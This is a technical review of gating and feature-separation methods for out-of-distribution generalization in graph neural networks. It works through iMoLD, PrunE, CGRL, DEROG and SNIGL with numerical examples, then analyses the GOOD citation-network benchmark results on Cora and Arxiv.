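iMoLD, the method proposed in *Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space*, uses two GNNs. One encodes the molecule as a matrix $H$ with a row for each atom. The other, the scorer, computes a weight for every entry of that matrix:

$$S = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathrm{GNN}_S(G)), \qquad H^{inv} = H \odot S, \qquad H^{spu} = H \odot (1 - S)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. iMoLD then pools the rows into one vector per molecule; for node classification, one would use the rows directly. iMoLD splits the representation after encoding, rather than splitting the molecule before encoding, because some properties depend on more than a subset of the atoms.

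Suppose a node's vector is $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and its gate is $(0.9, 0.2, 0.6)$. The invariant branch is then $(1.8, -0.2, 0.3)$ and the spurious branch is $(0.2, -0.8, 0.2)$. If the gate is the same for every node, this split only changes the scale of each coordinate. Dividing the invariant branch by the gate gives back $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and so does dividing the spurious branch by $(0.1, 0.8, 0.4)$. Each branch therefore has the same information about the label as $h$. A linear classifier can undo the gate by using larger weights. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, may discourage this but does not prevent it.

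iMoLD's gate varies with the input, which makes the outcome less predictable. Information can disappear, since a value of 2 with a gate of 0.5 and a value of 1.25 with a gate of 0.8 both give 1. Information can also enter through the gate. If a coordinate equals 1 for every paper, and the scorer outputs 0.9 for heavily cited papers and 0.1 for the rest, the invariant branch now contains the citation count even though $h$ did not.

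The order of gating and summing over nodes also matters. If two neighbours have gates of 0.9 and 0.1, values of 3 and 1 give a gated sum of 2.8, as do values of 2 and 10, so the classifier can't distinguish the two cases. A fixed nonzero gate applied after the sum would preserve the difference between their totals, 4 and 12.

A coordinate gate can only separate signals that the encoder has put in different coordinates. Suppose the encoder outputs $(v + c,\ v - c)$, where $v$ is vocabulary and $c$ is citation count. Adding the two coordinates gives $2v$, which isolates vocabulary, but a gate of zeros and ones can't do this. Because the encoder and the gate train together, the encoder could learn to put $v$ and $c$ in separate coordinates, but only if some loss rewards it.

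The loss that iMoLD applies to the gate itself doesn't:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \big|\,\mathrm{mean}(S) - \gamma\,\big|$$

This fixes the gate's average at a chosen value $\gamma$ to keep the invariant branch from taking in too much or too little. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a gate of 0.5 everywhere meets this requirement but makes the two branches identical.

The per-node orthogonality penalty has a stronger effect on gated branches than on free ones. The inner product of the two branches is

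$$z^{inv} \cdot z^{spu} = \sum_j s_j (1 - s_j)\, h_j^2$$

which is 0.58 in the numerical example. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every non-zero coordinate has a gate of exactly 0 or 1. The penalty thus pushes the gate towards a hard choice for each coordinate, or pushes the coordinates themselves towards zero. As with free branches, it doesn't determine which signal belongs in which branch.

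### Making a gate discard information

A gate of exactly zero removes a coordinate completely, but a sigmoid never reaches zero. Adding noise after the gate limits how much information a small gate passes. If a coordinate is normally distributed with variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1, the output of a gate with value $s$ carries $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + s^2/0.1)$ bits about the coordinate, which is 1.59 bits for a gate of 0.9 and 0.24 bits for a gate of 0.2. The encoder can offset a small gate by enlarging its output. If it multiplies the coordinate by ten, even the gate of 0.2 passes 2.68 bits, so the method must also limit the size of the coordinates.

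Quantisation replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. With 1,024 entries, the result can carry at most 10 bits. This limits the total amount of information without singling out the spurious part. iMoLD quantises the node vectors before gating them, but then adds the original vector back:

$$h' = Q(h) + h$$

where $Q(h)$ is the nearest codebook entry. This sum still determines $h$ completely. With codebook entries −1 and 1, for example, 0.3 becomes 1.3 and −0.3 becomes −1.3. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because when $h$ moves in some direction, its nearest entry never moves backwards along that direction, so two different vectors cannot end up with the same sum. The quantisation in iMoLD may still help training, for instance through the loss that pulls vectors towards codebook entries, but it is not an information bottleneck.

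The paper's ablations compare both designs. On a dataset where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, iMoLD reached a ROC-AUC of 72.9% under covariate shift. This fell to 70.2% without quantisation and to 72.4% without adding the original vector back, which makes quantisation a real bottleneck. On PCBA, a larger dataset with 128 prediction tasks, leaving out the original vector lowered average precision under concept shift from 18.2% to 13.0%.

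### Gates on edges

An edge gate gives each link a weight $a_{uv}$, so that the message to node $v$ becomes $\sum_u a_{uv} h_u$. CIA-LRA's edge mask is of this kind. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribtuion Generalization*, proposed an edge gate for whole graphs called PrunE. A small network computes a score $w_{uv}$ from the vectors at the two ends of the edge, and random noise turns the score into a decision:

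$$p_{uv} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{w_{uv} + \log r - \log(1 - r)}{\tau}\right), \qquad r \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0, 1)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $p_{uv}$ tends to be to 0 or 1. If the network rounds $p_{uv}$, an edge with a score of 2 survives in 88% of draws and an edge with a score of −2 in 12%. Unlike a fixed weight of 0.12, a missing edge can't be restored by rescaling. For the derivatives, the network uses the unrounded value. (The published formula for the final edge weight is $1 - p + p$, with the first $p$ treated as a constant when taking derivatives. That equals 1 for every edge, so the leading 1 presumably stands for the rounded value.)

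Two losses then act on the gate, in addition to the prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \mathbb{E}_G\left[\left(\frac{\sum a_{uv}}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \eta\right)^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_s = \mathbb{E}_G\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_s|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{E}_s} |p_{uv} - \epsilon|\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of edges in a graph. The size constraint $\mathcal{L}_e$ keeps a share $\eta$ of them, usually between 50% and 85%. The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ pushes the probabilities of the lowest-scoring edges, $\mathcal{E}_s$, towards a small number $\epsilon$.

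Yao and colleagues argue that removing spurious edges is safer than selecting invariant ones. They think most spurious edges are easy to recognise because they carry little information about the label, while the prediction loss prevents the model from removing informative edges. They accept that spurious edges strongly correlated with the label may remain, but consider this less harmful than losing part of the invariant subgraph. In tests on synthetic graphs with known invariant edges, their method, PrunE, kept more of those edges than three methods that select them directly, but it also kept a few spurious ones.

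Experiments on these synthetic graphs also tested how far a gate has to close. On one version of the data, accuracy was 91.6% with $\epsilon = 0.01$, 88.1% with 0.1, 80.9% with 0.3 and 74.5% with 0.5, where results also varied widely between runs. Accuracy declined less regularly on a second version. A decline would be expected if the network can compensate for a small weight but not for a missing edge.

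PrunE's theory assumes the fully informative case, in which the label is a function of the invariant subgraph plus noise that is independent of the whole graph. In the partially informative case, the prediction loss also discourages pruning spurious edges that help predict the label. The edge budget further limits how many edges the method can remove. If 20% of the edges are invariant and the gate keeps 75%, then at least 55% of all edges are spurious edges that the gate keeps.

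In citation networks, many of a paper's references are redundant as evidence of its subject, so an edge gate can drop them with little increase in prediction loss. The gate can't remove a spurious feature from the paper's own vector, and it may not hide the citation count. If every edge gets a weight of 0.5, for example, the weights add up to half the number of links, so the count can be recovered from their sum.

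A trained edge gate may not select anything. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Graph Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Causality*, examined LECI, a 2023 method meant to give causal edges weights near 1 and other edges weights near 0. On the HIV data, with molecules divided by their core structure (scaffold) under covariate shift, LECI gave all 166,694 edges of the test graphs the same weight, 0.7068. In three other settings, the lowest weight was at least 0.83. LECI still scored 72.5 in the HIV scaffold setting, slightly above ERM's 72.0, but edge selection at test time can't explain the difference.

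### Gates on whole branches

A branch gate runs several versions of a layer in parallel and mixes their outputs:

$$z_v' = z_v + \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_{v,k}\, f_k(v)\Big), \qquad \sum_k g_{v,k} = 1$$

Here $f_k(v)$ is the output of branch $k$ for node $v$ and its neighbours. These branches are alternatives, sometimes called experts, and the method does not label any of them invariant or spurious.

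CaNet, a method for node classification, sets the weights $g_{v,k}$ from an estimate of the node's environment. According to Lu and colleagues, CaNet attributes OOD errors to hidden environments that affect both the graph and the label, and infers pseudo-environments because the true ones are unavailable. In the citation example, one branch might learn to use citation counts for older papers and another to ignore them for recent ones. If the estimate for a paper were 90% older and 10% recent, the first branch would get a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

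Such a gate lets the network use a spurious feature where it helps prediction. But the gate's weights always sum to one over the existing branches, so a paper from a new environment still gets a mixture of rules learned for old ones. CaNet also infers its environments from pooled data, which alone cannot reveal which features are invariant.

CGRL, the method of Lu and colleagues, has the same general form. In its GCN version, each branch applies its own weight matrix to the node's vector and the sum over its neighbours:

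$$f_k(v) = \Big[\sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{z_u}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\ \Big\|\ z_v\Big]\, W_k$$

where $\|$ joins two vectors end to end and $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$. The gate is what they call a causal modulation matrix:

$$\Gamma_{v,k} = \frac{\exp\big((Z_v + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k'} \sum_{u} \exp\big((Z_u + g_{k'})/\tau\big)}$$

Here $Z_v$ is the representation of node $v$, and $g_k$ is random noise that CGRL uses only in training. The gate is meant to give high scores to nodes with invariant signals and low scores to nodes dominated by environmental noise.

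The published formula can't do this because $Z_v$ is a vector where the formula needs a single score, and it is the same for every branch, so only the noise $g_k$ distinguishes the branches. In training, all nodes would therefore give the most weight to the same randomly chosen branch, and at test time every branch would get equal weight. The denominator also sums over all nodes in the graph, so with Cora's 2,708 papers and three branches, the average weight would be 1/8,124. The update rule for the GCN version has a further sum over all nodes, which would add the same vector to every paper. These are probably notation errors, and the implementation presumably computes a separate score for each node and branch. Even so, nothing in the gate itself links a high score to invariance, so that link would have to come from the training losses.

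PrunE uses noise to help train an all-or-nothing decision. Lu and colleagues instead add it to keep the gate from putting nearly all its weight on one branch, because a gate that does so may have specialised in the training environments. They show that a plain softmax gives more extreme scores than the noisy version on Cora, but they don't compare the resulting accuracy.

CGRL's published ablation removes each training loss in turn but never the gate, so the experiments don't show how much of CGRL's accuracy comes from gating. The closest test varies the number of branches from one to five. Three worked best on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, while on another version of Cora the number made little difference. With one branch, the gate can't choose between branches but can still weight the nodes, so even this setting doesn't fully remove gating.

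### Swapping spurious branches in training

The simplest fusion rule passes only the invariant branch to the classifier, as iMoLD does. With a soft gate, this branch may still contain everything that was in $h$. iMoLD therefore adds a loss that combines the invariant branch of one molecule $i$ with the spurious branch of another molecule $j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{inv} = -\sum_i \cos\Big(z_i^{inv},\ \omega\big(z_i^{inv} \,\|\, z_j^{spu}\big)\Big)$$

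A small network $\omega$ receives the joined vectors and is trained to reproduce $z_i^{inv}$, which the loss treats as a fixed target. This is meant to make the invariant branch insensitive to changes in the spurious one. But $\omega$ can copy $z_i^{inv}$ from its input and ignore the rest, which minimizes the loss whatever the invariant branch contains.

iMoLD's ablations never remove the gate on its own, but two variants come close to isolating it. One is ERM with quantisation and no gate. The other has the gate and its size penalty but not $\mathcal{L}_{inv}$.

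| | HIV, covariate | HIV, concept | PCBA, covariate | PCBA, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, no gate | 70.18 | 73.14 | 17.84 | 16.59 |
| Quantisation and gate, no $\mathcal{L}_{inv}$ | 70.73 | 71.89 | 17.55 | 17.05 |
| Full iMoLD | 72.93 | 74.32 | 18.02 | 18.21 |

The gate alone raised two scores and lowered two. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{inv}$ raised all four by 0.5 to 2.4 points, although the standard deviations over ten runs are similar. The loss seems to help, but the argument for it doesn't explain why.

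DisC and CAL, two 2022 methods for whole graphs, use a more demanding swap. Their classifier has to predict the label of graph $i$ from the invariant branch of $i$ and the spurious branch of a different graph. In the earlier coin example, the vocabulary indicates the correct label for 90% of papers and the citation count for 80%. A citation count taken from a random paper is right only half the time, so the classifier learns to ignore it.

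As with inverse propensity weighting, this works only if the split is already correct. If the branches are reversed, the classifier is left with the citation count. The swap also makes a citation count in the spurious branch useless for prediction, while the same count in the invariant branch still lowers the prediction loss. Training therefore favors moving the count into the invariant branch, and another loss has to keep it out.

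### Discarding or keeping the spurious branch

Discarding spurious features makes sense if the aim is to do well in the worst environment that might occur. Xu and colleagues object that real labels often depend on the supposedly irrelevant features. In their example, drugs share the substructure that binds to a receptor, but each drug's side groups determine whether it reaches the receptor.

Xu and colleagues support this with a test of CIGA, the method from Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper. On two versions of the HIV data, CIGA's spurious part predicted the test labels about as well as its causal part, with losses of 0.1035 for both parts on one version, and 0.2220 and 0.2218 on the other. On a dataset of tweets, the spurious part did slightly better. They conclude that the environment carries information about the label. But the result would be the same if the split had failed and both parts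 contained the same signals.

Their own method, DEROG, uses both kinds of information. It first predicts a provisional label $\tilde Y$, then computes an environment vector $E$ from the graph and that label, and finally predicts

$$\hat G = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\mathrm{GNN}_1([X, E, \tilde Y], A)\big), \qquad \hat Y = \mathrm{MLP}\Big(\mathrm{Readout}\big(\mathrm{GNN}_2([X, E, \tilde Y], A) \odot \hat G\big)\Big)$$

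Here $X$ contains the node features, $A$ contains the links, Readout pools the nodes, and MLP is a small classifier. $\hat G$ is a coordinate gate like iMoLD's, except that it depends on the inferred environment and that the classifier also receives information about that environment.

In an ablation on the HIV data with scaffold-based covariate shift, replacing $E$ with random noise lowered DEROG's score from 76.9 to 69.4, replacing the gate lowered it to 68.9, and replacing both lowered it to 61.1. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that both are necessary. However, ERM has neither and scored 72.0, so part of the drop must come from the noise. Multiplying every coordinate by a random number also corrupts the signal the gate was acting on, so training without the gate would test its contribution better.

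Whether a spurious feature helps depends on its relation to the label at test time. Suppose the vocabulary predicts the label correctly for 90% of papers, both in training and at test time. In training, the citation count is correct for 95%, and the two signals err independently given the label. A classifier that uses both then predicts the label indicated by the citation count whenever they disagree. The table shows its accuracy as the count's reliability changes.

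| Citation count right at test time | Vocabulary alone | Both, with the rule from training | Both, with a re-estimated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 95% |

A reversed correlation is as useful as the original one if the classifier accounts for the reversal. Without labels from the new environment, it needs another way to detect the reversal.

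Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose SNIGL, their method for whole graphs, in *Unifying invariant and variant features for graph out-of-distribution*. SNIGL trains one classifier on the invariant part and fits a second on the spurious part in the test environment, using pseudo-labels, which are predictions treated as labels. It then corrects for errors in the pseudo-labels and combines the two classifiers. Eastwood and colleagues (2023) developed a similar idea for data without a graph.

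In the example, suppose the count is right for only 5% of the new papers. It then agrees with the vocabulary for $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 14\%$ of them, so treating the pseudo-labels as correct would put the count's accuracy at 14%. Correcting for the vocabulary's known 90% accuracy gives the true figure, $(0.14 - 0.1)/0.8 = 5\%$. This correction needs no new labels, but it assumes that the vocabulary is as accurate as before.

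It also requires the two signals to be independent given the label. Chen and colleagues assume the partially informative causal graph, where this holds. Bayes' rule then gives a simple way to combine two predictions:

$$\frac{P(y \mid C, S)}{P(y' \mid C, S)} = \frac{P(y \mid C)}{P(y' \mid C)} \cdot \frac{P(y \mid S)}{P(y' \mid S)} \cdot \frac{P(y')}{P(y)}$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the two classes. In the fully informative case, this formula counts the same evidence twice. Take the earlier example in which the label matches the topic 90% of the time and the citation count matches the topic 80% of the time. Once the topic is known, the count adds nothing, so the correct probability is 90%. On its own, the count predicts the label with 74% accuracy, and the formula would raise the combined probability to 96% when topic and count agree.

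Chen and colleagues' reason for using the spurious part at all is that invariant features may be inadequate for some classes. A feature can be sufficient for a label without being necessary, like a technical term that appears in a tenth of database papers and nowhere else. It can also be necessary without being sufficient, like a word that appears in every database paper and in half of the others. They select invariant features by a lower bound on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the probability that the label would be present with the feature and absent without it:

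$$PNS(c, y) \ \ge\ \max\left(\frac{P(y \mid c) - P(y)}{1 - P(c)},\ 0\right)$$

With two equally common subjects, the bound is 0.53 for the technical term, 0.67 for the common word, and 0.8 for a vocabulary signal that is right 90% of the time in both classes. The fraction equals $P(y \mid c) - P(y \mid \text{not } c)$, which is how much more often the label occurs with the feature than without it. A spurious feature can score just as well in the training data. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that existing methods have identified the invariant part, a step they describe as easy. If that part contains the citation count, its pseudo-labels will follow the count after a reversal, and the second classifier will learn those mistakes.

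A citation network suits this approach in one respect, because the words and links of new papers are available before anyone assigns their subjects. But the method needs enough new papers from a single environment to estimate the new correlation. If the count is a good signal for half the new papers and a reversed one for the other half, the estimate averages the two, and the count looks uninformative for all of them.

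## Results on citation networks

Researchers usually test node-level methods on GOOD, which Lu and colleagues call a standard testbed. Two of its datasets are citation networks. GOOD-Cora comes from a version of Cora with 19,793 papers in 70 classes, which is fuller than the one Kipf and Welling used. GOOD-Arxiv is the ogbn-arxiv network, which has 40 subject areas. The networks are real, but the shifts come from how Gui and colleagues divide the papers into training and test sets, which affects how the scores should be interpreted.

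### How GOOD divides the papers

Gui and colleagues divide Cora by degree and by word diversity, the number of vocabulary words that occur in a paper. They divide Arxiv by degree and by publication year. Each property gives one covariate split and one concept split per dataset, for eight splits in all.

For a covariate split, the papers are sorted by a property such as degree, the sorted list is cut into domains, and whole domains are assigned to training, validation or testing. In the Cora split by degree, 12,171 papers fall in the training domains, 3,841 in the OOD validation set and 3,781 in the OOD test set. Of the papers in the training domains, 1,979 are held out for ID validation and another 1,979 for ID testing, leaving 8,213 for training.

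For a concept split, Gui and colleagues have to change how the property relates to the label by selecting papers, because they can't alter a real citation network. They admit each paper to a group with a probability that depends on its property and label. The remaining papers all go into the last group.

A simplified example shows why this reverses the correlation. Suppose half the papers are heavily cited and, independently, half belong to classes called "high" and the rest to classes called "low". Call a paper matched if it is heavily cited and "high", or rarely cited and "low". If the training set contains 80% of the matched papers and 20% of the others, then 80% of the training papers are matched, but only 20% of the remaining papers are.

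The benchmark divides classes into high and low because choosing a separate probability for each of 70 classes would be impractical. This division also limits how useful the added correlation can be. From the property, a model can learn at most which of the two sets a paper's class belongs to, which is 1 bit, while identifying one of 70 equally common classes takes 6.1 bits.

Two further choices make the task easier than it would be in real use. Between a third and a half of all papers have training labels, a far larger share than in Kipf and Welling's version of Cora. Gui and colleagues also select nodes with masks without splitting the graph, so a training paper can have test papers among its neighbours. Unless the software removes those links, the words of the test papers enter the computation during training, an advantage that a classifier for papers not yet written would not have.

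### What ERM loses

Each split has two validation sets, which determine the checkpoint (the saved state of the network during training) that goes on to the test. The ID validation set contains papers like the training papers. The OOD validation set contains papers from a shifted distribution that differs from the test distribution as well. In 2022, Gui and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN with ERM and obtained the following accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

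| Split | ID test | OOD test, ID validation | OOD test, OOD validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, words, covariate | 70.43 | 64.44 | 64.86 |
| Cora, degree, covariate | 72.27 | 55.76 | 56.30 |
| Arxiv, year, covariate | 72.69 | 70.64 | 71.08 |
| Arxiv, degree, covariate | 77.47 | 58.53 | 58.91 |
| Cora, words, concept | 66.05 | 64.20 | 64.60 |
| Cora, degree, concept | 68.71 | 60.38 | 60.54 |
| Arxiv, year, concept | 74.76 | 65.70 | 67.32 |
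| Arxiv, degree, concept | 75.27 | 61.77 | 62.99 |

The loss in accuracy ranges from less than two percentage points to more than eighteen. It is small in the covariate split by year, where accuracy falls from 72.69% to 71.08%. That split is the closest to how someone would use such a classifier, and any remedy could recover little accuracy there.

The largest losses are in the covariate splits by degree. Spurious features may not be the cause, since papers with few links are harder to classify in any case. Suppose each paper in a neighbourhood indicates the right subject 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote over nine papers is then right 90% of the time, and a vote over three is right 78% of the time. In this example, accuracy falls by twelve points from well-connected to poorly connected papers, and no invariance penalty could recover the loss, because no relation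 has changed and the classifier uses nothing spurious.

The benchmark's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from the difficulty of the test papers rather than the shift. With a random division of Cora, ERM scored 69.42%. The training domains of the split by degree hold 61% of all papers. If the network trained on the random division was right for 72.27% of those papers, as in the ID test, it must have been right for about 65% of the rest. So roughly 7 of the 16 points lost on Cora would appear without any shift. The same calculation for Arxiv gives 11 of 19 points. The OOD test set contains only part of the remaining papers, and if those are the most poorly connected ones, difficulty accounts for even more of the loss. Training on papers of every degree and scoring the network on the same OOD test papers would test this directly.

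The covariate splits also rest on the assumption that the sorting property is unrelated to the label. Gui and colleagues describe word diversity as irrelevant to a paper's class, though they concede that completely unrelated features may be hard to isolate in practice. Degree is probably related to subject, because fields differ in how much they cite. If 70% of machine-learning papers but only 50% of database papers lie above the cut-off, and both subjects are equally common, machine learning makes up 58% of the papers above the cut-off and 38% of those below it. The split then also changes the class frequencies, so it is no longer a pure covariate shift. A pure covariate shift requires a property that the researcher assigns independently of the label, and real citation data contain no such property.

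### The 2022 baselines

Gui and colleagues ran eight other methods on the citation networks. Besides IRM, VREx and EERM, they included GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training environment, and SRGNN, which makes the training data resemble a sample from another distribution. Mixup is a general method of data augmentation that trains the network on weighted blends of two examples. The table gives the difference from ERM in OOD accuracy, in percentage points, with OOD validation:

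| Split | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO | Mixup | EERM | SRGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, words, covariate | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.14 | +0.37 | −2.88 | −0.20 |
| Cora, degree, covariate | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +1.90 | +0.58 | −1.52 |
| Arxiv, year, covariate | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.26 | out of memory | −0.25 |
| Arxiv, degree, covariate | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.17 | −1.31 | out of memory | −1.39 |
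| Cora, words, concept | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.16 | −1.51 | +0.02 |
| Cora, degree, concept | +0.69 | +0.04 | +0.11 | +3.11 | −2.16 | +0.54 |
| Arxiv, year, concept | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −2.48 | out of memory | −0.15 |
| Arxiv, degree, concept | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.11 | −1.71 | out of memory | −0.90 |

VREx stayed within a tenth of a point of ERM on every split, and IRM did so on seven of the eight. The benchmark gives both methods better conditions than the random groups in Li and colleagues' experiments, because its environments are based on the property that shifts. In the covariate split by year, the environments are groups of publication years. Using them still made no visible difference, but the gap between ID and OOD accuracy was only 1.6 points, which left little room for one.

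In the concept splits, the training environments may be part of the reason. Gui and colleagues give them similar correlations because mixing very different ones would weaken the spurious signal, but this leaves little variation for IRM and VREx to use. Suppose the citation count matches the label for 97% of papers in one training environment and 95% in the other, while the vocabulary matches it for 90% in both. A classifier that uses only the count has an average cross-entropy of 0.17 (with natural logarithms), and one that uses only the vocabulary has 0.33. The count classifier's loss differs by only 0.064 between the environments, a variance of 0.001. The VREx objective is therefore lower for the vocabulary classifier only if the penalty weight $\beta$ exceeds about 156.

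A low penalty weight would also explain why the scores are so close to ERM's, because the method is nearly identical to ERM when the weight is near zero. The scores alone do not show whether the penalty was too weak or worked as intended but did not help.

IRM did gain 0.69 points on one exception, the Cora concept split by degree. Training noise is unlikely to explain this gain, given ten runs and standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.4. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024, IRM gained 0.99 points on this split with a GCN but only 0.06 with a GAT.

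GroupDRO scored best on three of the eight splits, tying with SRGNN on one of them. It beat ERM on those three by only 0.02, 0.13 and 0.17 points, so the number of wins is weak evidence of its value.

EERM, which trains generators to edit the links, performed worse than ERM on three of the four Cora splits and ran out of memory on Arxiv. Gui and colleagues conclude that its adversarial training is difficult and needs improvement.

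Mixup led on three of the four Cora splits, by as much as 3.1 points over ERM, although it is not designed to separate invariant from spurious features. On the Cora covariate split by degree, it raised ID accuracy by 2.3 points and OOD accuracy by 1.9, so it improved the classifier overall without making it more robust to the shift. On the concept split by degree, however, it raised OOD accuracy more than ID accuracy (3.1 versus 1.6 points). On Arxiv it lowered accuracy in three of four splits. Mixup also ran on a modified GCN, so the architecture may account for some of these differences.

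### The 2024 re-run

Wang and colleagues ran a larger set of methods on the same splits with both a GCN and a GAT, averaging over three runs and choosing models with OOD validation data. Their ERM scores for the GCN are within about half a point of those from 2022, which is a useful check on the set-up. The results for at least one other method, VREx, differed more. It scored 71.12% on the Arxiv covariate split by year in 2022 and 69.80% in the re-run.

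The table compares ERM and Mixup with CIA-LRA, their method that aligns nearby papers of the same class and uses neighbours' labels to choose the pairs:

| Split | GAT: ERM | GAT: Mixup | GAT: CIA-LRA | GCN: ERM | GCN: Mixup | GCN: CIA-LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, words, covariate | 63.75 | 65.70 | 68.59 | 64.76 | 65.07 | 65.95 |
| Cora, degree, covariate | 55.30 | 56.77 | 57.95 | 55.78 | 57.89 | 58.40 |
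| Arxiv, year, covariate | 71.53 | 71.78 | 71.79 | 70.98 | 71.62 | 71.81 |
| Arxiv, degree, covariate | 59.12 | 59.32 | 59.44 | 58.92 | 57.80 | 59.85 |
| Cora, words, concept | 64.38 | 65.42 | 68.05 | 64.32 | 64.45 | 65.07 |
| Cora, degree, concept | 61.36 | 63.97 | 67.08 | 60.24 | 63.65 | 63.71 |
| Arxiv, year, concept | 65.79 | 65.33 | 66.47 | 67.36 | 65.28 | 67.52 |
| Arxiv, degree, concept | 65.70 | 63.11 | 66.41 | 62.92 | 62.33 | 64.34 |

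CIA-LRA beat ERM on all eight splits with both networks, by an average of 2.4 points with the GAT and 1.4 with the GCN. The gains varied widely. On Cora split by word diversity, the gain under covariate shift was 4.8 points with the GAT and 1.2 with the GCN. On Arxiv, every gain under covariate shift was below one point.

CIA-LRA's advantage over Mixup is smaller. With the GCN, it led by less than one point on every Cora split, and by only 0.06 points on the concept split by degree. With the GAT, it led by 1.2 to 3.1 points on Cora, which is the best evidence in this comparison that it does more than improve training in general. But the main comparison includes only OOD accuracy, so it isn't clear whether CIA-LRA narrowed the accuracy gap between ID and OOD papers or raised both scores, as Mixup did on one of the Cora splits in 2022.

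CIA, the version that aligns papers of the same class across labelled environments, also beat ERM on every citation split with both networks. Its gains were modest, from 0.1 to 1.8 points, but more consistent than those of IRM or VREx. On Cora with the GAT, MatchDG, an earlier method built on a similar idea, averaged 62.2% over the four splits, close to CIA's 62.4%. Mixup averaged 63.0% and ERM 61.2%.

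An ablation by Wang and colleagues helps to show where the larger gain of CIA-LRA comes from. Averaged over the four Cora splits with the GAT, the full method scored 65.4%:

| Version of CIA-LRA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 65.42 |
| Without the weight for same-class neighbours | 63.91 |
| Without the weight for distance | 63.64 |
| Without the edge mask | 63.39 |
| Without the weight for other-class neighbours | 63.22 |
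| With the weight for same-class neighbours reversed | 62.70 |

Removing any one part of the method lowers the score by 1.5 to 2.2 points. These losses add up to 7.5 points, well above the full method's 4.2-point gain over ERM, so the parts depend on each other and the gain can't be divided into fixed shares.

In the last row, reversing the weight makes the method favour pairs that differ in their share of same-class neighbours, which according to Wang and colleagues damages the invariant features. This version still beat ERM by 1.5 points, so a good part of the gain remains even when one of the rules for telling invariant from spurious differences is reversed. Pulling nearby papers of the same class together may help simply because it makes the classes easier to separate.

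### CaNet, CIT and EERM in the same comparison

CaNet, whose gate mixes several branches according to an inferred environment, did little better than ERM on Cora. With the GAT, it was 0.05 points ahead on the covariate split by degree and between 0.4 and 1.0 points behind on the other three splits. With the GCN, it was 1.6 points ahead on the covariate split by degree and within 0.4 points of ERM on the others. CIT, which moves node vectors between clusters, was between 0.5 and 2.2 points behind ERM on three Cora splits with the GAT and within 0.4 points of it on all splits with the GCN. Both methods ran out of memory on Arxiv.

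These results call for some caution because Wang and colleagues ran the methods as competitors to their own. They publish the settings they searched for most methods, but not for CaNet, CIT or MatchDG. CaNet's performance depends on choices such as the number of branches, and a setting that suits one dataset may not suit another. The re-run is evidence that CaNet does not automatically beat ERM on GOOD-Cora, but it doesn't show how well CaNet would do with as much tuning as CIA-LRA received.

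EERM was at a clearer disadvantage. To save memory and time, Wang and colleagues cut the number of generated environments from ten to seven and the number of adversarial steps from five to one. With the GAT, EERM scored 46.6% on the Cora covariate split by degree, nearly nine points below ERM. With the GCN on Cora, it still ran out of memory, so they copied the scores from 2022.

They also replaced the variance penalty in EERM with CIA, to test whether the penalty was lowering accuracy. Averaged over the covariate and concept splits, accuracy on Cora rose from 47.3% to 57.3% for degree and from 57.8% to 62.4% for word diversity. Both results are still below ERM with the same GAT (58.3% and 64.1%) and CIA without the generators (59.5% and 65.2%). The replacement recovered most of the accuracy that EERM lost relative to ERM, but the generated environments still did not help.

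### The choice of network can matter more than the method

With ERM on the Arxiv concept split by degree, the GAT scored 65.70% and the GCN 62.92%. This difference of 2.8 points is larger than the gain from CIA-LRA with either network. The GAT with ERM did better than the GCN with CIA-LRA, which scored 64.34%.

The order is reversed in the Arxiv concept split by year, where the GCN scored 67.36% with ERM, while the GAT scored 65.79% with ERM and 66.47% with CIA-LRA. Neither network is generally more robust, and a comparison that uses only one of them can misrepresent how much a method adds. A paper that changes both the network and the training loss needs an ERM baseline on the new network.

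The theory from Wang and colleagues gives a reason to expect larger gains with a GAT, which can learn how far to aggregate. On Cora, the GAT gained more than the GCN on all four splits, although the gains were almost equal on the covariate split by degree (2.65 and 2.62 points). On Arxiv, the GCN gained more on three of four splits. The networks also differ in other ways, including the learning rate, which Wang and colleagues chose for the GAT because the benchmark had no settings for it. So the Cora results are consistent with the theory but weak evidence for it.

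### Tuning and validation data

ERM usually has less to tune than the methods it is compared with. In the 2022 benchmark, each method had one or two settings of its own, and Gui and colleagues tried three to eight values for each split. The re-run lists four values for IRM and VREx and three for Mixup and GroupDRO. For CIA-LRA with the GAT, it lists four alignment weights and five distances, for 20 combinations. With the GCN, there are 25 combinations. Wang and colleagues also varied how they normalised the edge mask and used whichever version worked better on each split.

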